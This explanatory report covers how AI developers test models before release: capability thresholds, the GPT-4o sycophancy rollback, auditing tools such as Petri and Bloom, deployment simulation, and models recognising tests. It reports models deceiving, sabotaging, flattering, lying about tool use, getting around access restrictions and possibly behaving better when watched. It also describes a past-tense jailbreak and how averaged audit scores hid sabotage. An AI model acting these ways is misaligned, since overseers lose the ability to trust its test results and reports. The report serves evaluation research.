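This approach lets the company test a safeguard directly instead of trying to measure an unknown ability. Nobody can check a test for weapon-making ability against a model that has the ability, but testers can attack a filter today and see whether it works. The company still has to rule out the next level of danger, as Anthropic had to do for Claude Opus 4 before launch.

Anthropic had difficulty ruling out the next capability level for Claude Opus 4.6. In biology, it turned from automated tests to trials and expert red-teaming. In one trial, people with access to the model did about twice as well at creative biology tasks as people without it, but experts didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but said the case was less clear than it would like.

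To judge whether its model could automate AI research, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. None thought so, though some thought it might already be close with powerful enough tools around it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic based its conclusion primarily on this survey. Even if the 16 were a random sample, their unanimous answer would be consistent with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. They were also judging their own employer's model. Anthropic relied less on the survey by preparing a sabotage risk report to the standard it had set for models above the threshold.

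Testing still relied heavily on human judgement later in the year. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic tested whether the model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a new chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it couldn't. An outside review by MCNAIR noted that the company depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of was from May.

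A developer can also compare a new model with one it has already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons are quick and work even when every test is saturated, provided they don't miss a special strength of the new model. But any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one. For example, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

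Developers can also respond by restricting access. In June, after holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for everyone, with an older and weaker model answering questions on some risky topics. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, when it invited organisations doing useful security or biomedical work to apply for the less restricted version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

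Precautionary safeguards inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and they took effect in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A company that adds safeguards before it knows exactly what it needs should expect to make such corrections. It could state at launch what evidence would justify loosening them, so that customer complaints aren't enough on their own.

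## Finding misbehaviour that no test was written for

A developer testing for a dangerous ability knows what to look for, but misbehaviour can take a form that nobody thought to test. The model will then pass a fixed list of tests, however strict the thresholds are. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

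Before the launch, the update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, including its behaviour tests. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI was extending its tests of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

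Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others worried more about its tone and style, and the testers' checks did not explicitly include sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it.

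OpenAI thinks that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the change probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test had a similar weakness, because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery.

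Staff weighed good scores against a few testers' unease and chose to launch, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. Preregistering the existing tests wouldn't have helped, since the update did well on them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's impression. But it did not specify how strong an impression has to be, so staff could still talk themselves out of acting on one. Under a firmer rule, staff would hold the release until someone had turned the impression into a test and run it.

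### Why good results may not carry over to real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between test results and behaviour in real use an "evaluation gap". One of several reasons it gives is that many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can sometimes find the right answer by a shortcut, which makes it look more able than it is.

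A model can also do well on a sound benchmark but badly with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Similarly, when GPT-4o's manner changed, its advice also got worse, and the standard scores didn't reveal the problem. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers among more than 300,000 real interactions.

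Finally, testers can't think of everything users will do. Researchers have got past models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Better benchmarks would fix the shortcuts, but a developer can only find faults nobody has listed by searching more widely or making its tests more like real use.

### Open-ended auditing

In an open-ended audit, people or AI agents probe a model without a fixed list of faults to check. Anthropic turned to AI agents because models can now behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand. Its tool Petri, released in October 2025, starts from seed instructions, each describing a situation to explore. One AI model, the auditor, acts out the situation with the model under test over several turns, and can go back and try a different approach. A second AI model, the judge, scores the conversation for misbehaviour.

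When Anthropic ran Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, it found models that deceived people, undermined oversight and cooperated with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see the results as neutral.

Nobody knows how many faults a real model has, so researchers test auditors on models with faults planted in them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country. They then trained the models to resist questioning. This step produced most of the models' resistance, and afterwards they rarely admitted to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made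 ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best extra tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to audit. When these models had also received the stronger training against confession, the agent succeeded hardly any more often with the extra tools than with chat alone.

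Giving the agent conversations from Petri lowered its overall success slightly, to 30.9 per cent, but changed which faults it found. The agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with chat alone. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's ready-made seed instructions mostly involve chances for high-stakes sabotage. Even an open-ended audit therefore depends on its list of starting situations, because it tends to find faults close to them.

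This also limits what a developer can gain by repeating an audit. If each investigation had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would find the fault about 73 per cent of the time. But the agent found some behaviours almost every time and others rarely, so a developer would probably learn more by changing the tools and starting situations than by repeating the same audit.

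The percentages are at best a rough guide to real audits. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better. Real faults may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of Anthropic's own audit on five versions of Claude. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and the other two were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to sort the models into saboteurs and benign models, without knowing which was which, and got all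 five right.

Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the tool lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 out of 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, which nobody would notice. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the worst-scoring conversations.

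A developer that had fixed a threshold for the average score would therefore have passed two saboteurs. It could instead commit to having a person read, say, the 50 worst conversations, and to holding back the release if any contains confirmed sabotage. The trial supports this only for fairly obvious misbehaviour, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from the audit. But the trial was harder than a real audit in one respect, since even the benign versions misbehaved more than the Claude models then on sale, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

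### From a discovery to a fixed test

An audit can show that a model misbehaves, but it is a poor way to measure how often. The auditor steers conversations towards misbehaviour, so the share that go wrong depends on how hard the auditor pushes and where it starts. To get a rate they can compare with a threshold or with another model's, testers have to define the behaviour and test for it in new situations.

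Bloom, another tool from Anthropic's researchers, builds such tests. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) suggest exploring with Petri first and then measuring with Bloom. A tester describes one behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. AI agents then write many situations that might bring it out, act them out with the model and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

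The tester normally adjusts the description and instructions using a small sample, then freezes them before the full run. Even then, Bloom usually writes new situations each time, which makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising answers.

The recipe has to specify which AI models run the test. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the model that plays the user could shift the results substantially. In one case, a model with a planted quirk scored about six points above the ordinary version when most models played the user, but only one point above it when GPT-5 did. Results also depend on which model judges the conversations. Claude Opus 4.1's scores agreed fairly closely with people's on 40 conversations (a correlation of 0.86), while some other judges' scores agreed less closely.

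In a test with ten planted quirks, Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often.

Gupta and colleagues built four such tests in a few days. A developer with a 14-day wait before internal use could therefore spend the first week exploring and the second measuring what it had found. Staff would already know that the model had the fault when they chose a threshold, but they could still choose it before they knew how often the fault occurred, which is the figure they would be tempted to excuse.

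### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation takes its test situations from real use, whereas auditors have to imagine theirs. The developer collects recent conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if somebody asked the current model for help with a tax form last week, the new model answers the same request.

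OpenAI announced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. An automated audit first searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Staff add any it finds to their list and write instructions for an AI grader to count each kind. They then freeze the instructions and measure how often each kind occurs, to forecast its rate in the released model. After release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations.

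This procedure combines the search for new faults with a fixed test, and people can check the result. If a company publishes a forecast that its model will lie about using a tool in 200 of every 100,000 replies, the later count will show how far off the forecast was. An ordinary test score is not a prediction of this kind. But even with a forecast, someone still has to decide what rate is too high for release. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, it found more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4 in most categories, and it released GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

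The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), covers the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. They left out business customers, users who had not allowed this use of their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

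The grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to work in the background. None was called sycophancy, though encouraging delusions and fostering emotional dependence resemble some of GPT-4o's failures.

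### How the forecasts compared with real use

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. They expected the simulation to forecast its rates of misbehaviour better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. They also expected it to beat forecasts from what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, past requests that had made models misbehave. Finally, they expected no new kind of misalignment to appear in more than about 0.003 per cent of conversations.

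The simulation looked best when judged only on whether it predicted that a rate would go up or down. Across the three changes of model, both methods could make a prediction in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the hard prompts in seven (54 per cent).

That comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced a failure rate of 0.0 per cent for every model and so predicted no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. Nine of the original 13 cases also came from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed in retrospect.

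A more serious problem is that nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. When the researchers included the smaller changes, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 out of 27 changes, and the hard prompts correctly predicted 16.

For the registered comparisons, the researchers scored the forecast rates directly. If the forecast probability of a behaviour is *p*, and the behaviour occurs in *K* of *N* replies, the penalty per reply is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*. A lower penalty means the observed outcome was more likely under the forecast. The researchers averaged the penalties over the categories and calculated a p-value, which is roughly the chance that the simulation would show at least as large an advantage if it were really no better.

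| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecast | Against "no change" | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after improvements to the simulation | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The researchers froze the April forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, but those forecasts used simulation improvements made after GPT-5.4's release. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

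The final row differs because the researchers found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. They had calculated the hard-prompt forecasts wrongly and entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting these made the simulation look worse in both comparisons. The researchers therefore don't describe the result against hard prompts as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

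The simulation failed to beat "no change" mainly because many rates barely moved. When a rate stays nearly the same, the old rate is an excellent forecast, and the simulation only adds error. The simulation's forecast was off by a smaller factor than the "no change" forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

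A few common behaviours also had a large effect on the average penalty. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198.2, while the old rate was 65.0. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127.2, but the real rate was 322.3 and the old rate was 267.7. The simulation would have done better overall than the old rates if fabricated facts had been left out, but the registered comparison covered all 20 categories.

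Over all the releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if 10 cases were forecast, the real number might be 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

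The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real product. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, the large errors remained, so changes in what users asked could not explain them. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it believes was the main difference, but a new set of forecasts would be better evidence that the fix worked.

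Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover a fault. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. However, this is only one behaviour, it is fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the analysis.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, as the third hypothesis predicted. The limit of 0.003 per cent comes from the size of the sample. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of fewer than ten occurrences is about 0.5 per cent. Even with ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one occurred fewer than ten times would be at most 5 per cent. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. Treutlein and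 colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt this, because their tool's summaries left out sabotage that its judge had already flagged.

### Faults too rare to appear in the sample

A simulation can reveal a fault only if it appears in the sample. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sample of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10 million.

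| How often the failure occurs | 200,000 conversations | 1 million | 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Once in 1 million | 18% | 63% | Over 99% |
| Once in 10 million | 2% | 10% | 95% |

These figures hold only if the grader recognises every such failure. If it recognises half of them, the 10 per cent chance falls to about 5 per cent.

Measuring a rate takes more data than seeing a fault once. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and about 37 per cent of such samples would contain none.

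Developers can search more efficiently by taking more of their sample from risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, only when users ask about doses of medicine, and 1 per cent of conversations include such questions. The failure then occurs once in 100,000 of those conversations, so a million of them would contain about ten cases. The developer could divide the measured rate by 100 to get the overall rate. But the developer has to guess where the failure is likely to occur, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

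OpenAI therefore uses simulation in addition to red-teaming and tests of specific dangers. Simulation is suited to finding common faults that do moderate harm. To check for a rare act that could do enormous harm, such as sabotaging a safety system, testers have to create the opportunity and see what the model does.

### Tools and uses that past conversations lack

A larger sample doesn't help when the new model can do something its predecessor could not. If a company lets its model send emails for the first time, none of the old conversations will show how it uses that ability. Users may also bring harder problems to a more capable model. Changes in users' requests caused fairly small errors within the GPT-5 series, but OpenAI's researchers warn against assuming the same after a big change in a model's abilities.

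Agents are difficult to simulate even when their tools are old. An agent may make hundreds of requests to other programs, and the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting the unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees, OpenAI's researchers instead had another AI model simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A separate AI model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra material, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

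Companies keep users' conversations private, which is a further problem for outside evaluators. The researchers tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were still right about which of two models misbehaved less in about 64 per cent of comparisons, somewhat better than chance. OpenAI found that they were least reliable for technical work and agents, where people's use of AI has changed most since the collection was made. An outsider could use them to check a company's claims about ordinary chat, but should rely on them much less for a new coding agent.

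Some misbehaviour also develops over many replies, but OpenAI's simulation replaces only one. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments concerned faults that a grader can see in a single reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a fault that emerges only over several replies. An assistant annoyed a user by ending eight replies in a row with a question about whether to take the obvious next step, which would have been harmless if asked once.

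Sheahan found that case by having AI models search real conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, then work out whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. The search doesn't need a list of faults, but it can't begin until people are using the model. It would also probably miss much flattery, since flattered users are often pleased.

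Limited internal use can expose misbehaviour that tests missed before a model is released to the public. This happened in 2026 with an OpenAI model that could work on one problem for a very long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered, such as getting around restrictions on what it could reach. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually and were a problem only in combination. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it.

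OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It restored limited access after replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because the replay used known incidents, it was a fair test of whether OpenAI had dealt with those faults but weak evidence about faults that had not yet appeared.

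## Models that recognise tests

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to tell from real use than tests that staff write. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves better than it would with a real user, the developer gets a reassuring result that won't hold after release. Testers were running into this by autumn 2025. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when Anthropic was testing it, and that it told researchers it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening".

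### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

People use "evaluation awareness" to mean three different things: that a model can tell a test from real use, that it writes in its reasoning that it thinks it is being tested, or that it behaves differently as a result. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still do what it would have done anyway.

Recognising a test directly invalidates the result only if the model changes its behaviour in response. A capability evaluation still works if the model recognises it and tries its best. Recognition undermines it only if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognition is a bigger problem for alignment evaluations, because testers want to know what the model does when it thinks the situation is real.

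Suppose a model cheats on 4 per cent of the tasks it believes are real work and never on tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test tasks, testers will measure a cheating rate of 2 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, they will measure 0.2 per cent. But if recognition made no difference to its behaviour, they would measure the true 4 per cent in both cases. So the recognition rate alone doesn't show how wrong a result is. Tests could also overstate cheating, since a model that thinks a scenario is a game might cheat more than it would in real work.

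The change in behaviour is also the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Testers would have to compare what the model did with what it would have done if it had believed the same situation was real. Making the scenario more realistic changes the scenario as well as the model's belief. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down its actual reasons.

### How easily GPT-5.2 recognised tests

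In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They collected records of GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations, simulated conversations and ordinary tests. The tests included alignment evaluations for scheming and cheating, two public benchmarks of coding and mathematics, and two private benchmarks that OpenAI uses in its system cards. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each record and classified it as a test or as real use.

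This detector labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled came mainly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

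The detector recognised the private benchmarks as readily as the public ones. A model can therefore identify a test it hasn't seen before, and keeping the questions secret doesn't hide the test's format.

The detector had been told to look for tests, but a model working on a task may not reason about whether it is being tested. The researchers therefore had other AI monitors read GPT-5.2's reasoning. One looked for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, and another for metagaming, which is reasoning about how others will grade or oversee the model's work.

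| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model writes that someone is testing it | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 61.87–76.03% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. That is a large improvement over written tests, although the replayed conversations covered ordinary chat, where a model has few chances to do anything drastic.

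The monitors also rated how much such thoughts influenced the model's decisions, and found influence more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations. These ratings are the study's only evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour. They depend on how a monitor interprets the model's written reasoning, and the researchers warn that future models may reason less legibly or leave out important steps.

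### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing assessment

A model can become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. The UK's AI Security Institute found this pattern when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
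| Picks the test from a test and a real conversation | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness of being tested fell by about four-fifths between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The 45.5 per cent figure might be misleading by itself, because a model that called everything a test would score 100. But Opus 4.6 also did better than its predecessors when it had to choose between two conversations, where calling everything a test can't improve the score.

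The institute found no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged safety research. It cautioned that the model might behave differently when offered a real opportunity.

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the two checkpoints it received in late January. It saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It therefore asked readers not to treat its work as evidence that the model was or wasn't aligned. Anthropic launched the model 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

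Apollo saw frequent mentions of testing, while the institute counted them in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The two used different scenarios and perhaps different checkpoints, so a rate of awareness describes a particular model on a particular test.

Anthropic could rely on its own audits and the institute's results, but the published record does not show that it had decided beforehand what to do if an outside tester could not reach a conclusion. A developer could promise in advance, for instance, to extend the test period or to restrict the model's use until someone has finished the assessment.

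### Suppressing a model's sense of being in a test

Anthropic investigated whether recognising tests changed Opus 4.6's behaviour. Its researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one implying a test and the other not, and recorded the network's internal activity for each. They subtracted one recording from the other to get a pattern associated with the idea of a test. They built four such patterns from different kinds of prompts and suppressed each while repeating their alignment evaluations. As a control, they suppressed patterns from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

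One of the four patterns, which came from contrasting a simulated test conversation with an ordinary one, made a clear difference. When the researchers suppressed it, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more in the automated audits, mostly by helping with misuse or obeying harmful instructions from an operator. Its misbehaviour rose above the normal rate for Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. In scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever pattern they suppressed.

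Anthropic considers two explanations for the rise. The model may be more willing to help real users with misuse than the ordinary audits indicate. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

The near-zero results are less reassuring than they look, because the suppression of test recognition was incomplete. The researchers used a second tool, which translates internal activity into words, to check the blackmail scenario for recognition that the model did not mention. Without suppression, the tool found very high rates of it. Suppression cut these rates substantially, but they remained fairly high. The experiment therefore can't show what the model would do if it were fully convinced that the scenario was real.

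The second tool may also overcount. It examined 50 points in each response and counted the response if any point suggested awareness of being tested. If the tool wrongly flagged 2 per cent of points, independently of one another, it would count about 64 per cent of responses that involved no such awareness.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging separately. Suppressing the same patterns had no significant effect on two sets of biology questions. It also compared versions of the model from different stages of training, since a model that began to hide an ability would get worse at the relevant tasks. Performance dropped markedly on eight of about 200 tasks. Refusals and other ordinary causes explained six of the drops. Anthropic did not fully understand the other two, both on tasks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a brief investigation pointed to harmless variation.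 It acknowledges that these checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned.

### More signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra

The news site Forkast reported that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI later added a caution to the model's system card that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the company's findings on awareness.

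GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of test awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is therefore losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time.

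Arithmetic supports the argument if recognising a test suppresses misbehaviour, but more signs of recognition don't establish that it does. Suppose both models misbehave in 1 per cent of test runs and never do so when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 40 per cent of the tests and the newer one 60 per cent, they misbehave in about 1.7 and 2.5 per cent of the tasks they take for real. The newer model's rate on those tasks is then 50 per cent higher, even though the two models have the same test score. Mowshowitz also considers it safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. Two successive models are weak evidence for "always", though the UK institute found a change in the same direction between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

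### Tests fixed early and tests built late

Publishing a safety test early can make its results more credible, but it can also increase evaluation awareness. A developer that publishes its test long before a model exists can show that it didn't shape the test to suit the results. But the test and articles about it can then enter the training data of later models. A model may then recognise the scenario even if nobody trained it for that test.

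When answers to a capability test leak, the developer can sometimes correct the score. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, where some of the answers have leaked. In March 2026 Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had reached 11 answers in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Developers can't fix an alignment test this way, because the scenario only has to seem familiar to the model, and testers can't block the model's memory of it.

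A test built late for one model avoids this problem, and nobody can have trained the model to pass it. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after training, to see whether good behaviour carried over to new situations. But a late test hasn't itself been tested, so good behaviour may only mean that the scenario was confusing, the grader was faulty or the temptation was too weak. To find out, testers would run the test on older models and on a model with a planted fault, then have people check the grades. If building a test takes two weeks and checking it takes another, a tester who receives the model 12 days before launch can't finish. Late design also gives designers back some of the freedom that fixing a test was meant to remove, because they may already know how the model behaves.

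Testers who write their scenarios before the model arrives can check them for realism on the previous model, using a detector like OpenAI's. If the detector labels 99 per cent of the test records as tests, the scenarios need rewriting. A good result may not hold for the next model, even if nobody leaks the test, because that model may be better at recognising tests. The UK institute's simulations fooled Opus 4.5 far more often than Opus 4.6.

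A developer could also set a limit, before testing, on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. It might register that if the model mentions testing in more than 5 per cent of runs, a clean result will count as inconclusive, not as a pass. The limit would have to cover more than mentions, because a limit on mentions alone would have favoured Opus 4.6 over its predecessors, which were worse at recognising tests.

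### Private items, renewed items and real conversations

Testers have three main ways to keep a test from becoming familiar, and each makes it harder to compare models in a different way.

| Source of items | What it helps with | What it leaves | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items, kept unchanged | Memorised questions | Recognisable format | Easy until items leak or scores saturate |
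| New items each round | Memorised questions, including leaked ones | Recognisable format, unchecked items | Fair within a round, unreliable between rounds |
| Replayed real conversations | Recognisable format | Rare and dangerous situations | Fair on the same conversations, hard between companies |

Keeping test questions private does the least harm to comparisons between models. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on its private benchmark of safeguards against chemical misuse, and readers can rank those models directly. However, outsiders can't inspect the questions. The questions also become less secret with use, because testing a model through its developer's own service means sending the questions to that developer.

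Gray Swan renews its tests by holding public competitions, in which people attack models whose names are concealed. It has held 19 since September 2024. In the round from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent across the 24 models. These rates are comparable because the models faced the same round. If 2 per cent of attacks on a model succeeded in an earlier round and 3 per cent in this one, the model might not have got worse, since the tasks and the attackers had changed.

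The same applies to renewed alignment tests. Suppose an old model cheats on 4 per cent of the old items and 8 per cent of the new ones, while its successor cheats on 6 per cent of the new ones. The successor has improved, but it looks worse if its score is compared with the old model's score on the old items. To discover this, testers need continued access to the old model and have to pay for the extra runs. Keeping some old items in each round is cheaper, but those items are the most likely to have leaked.

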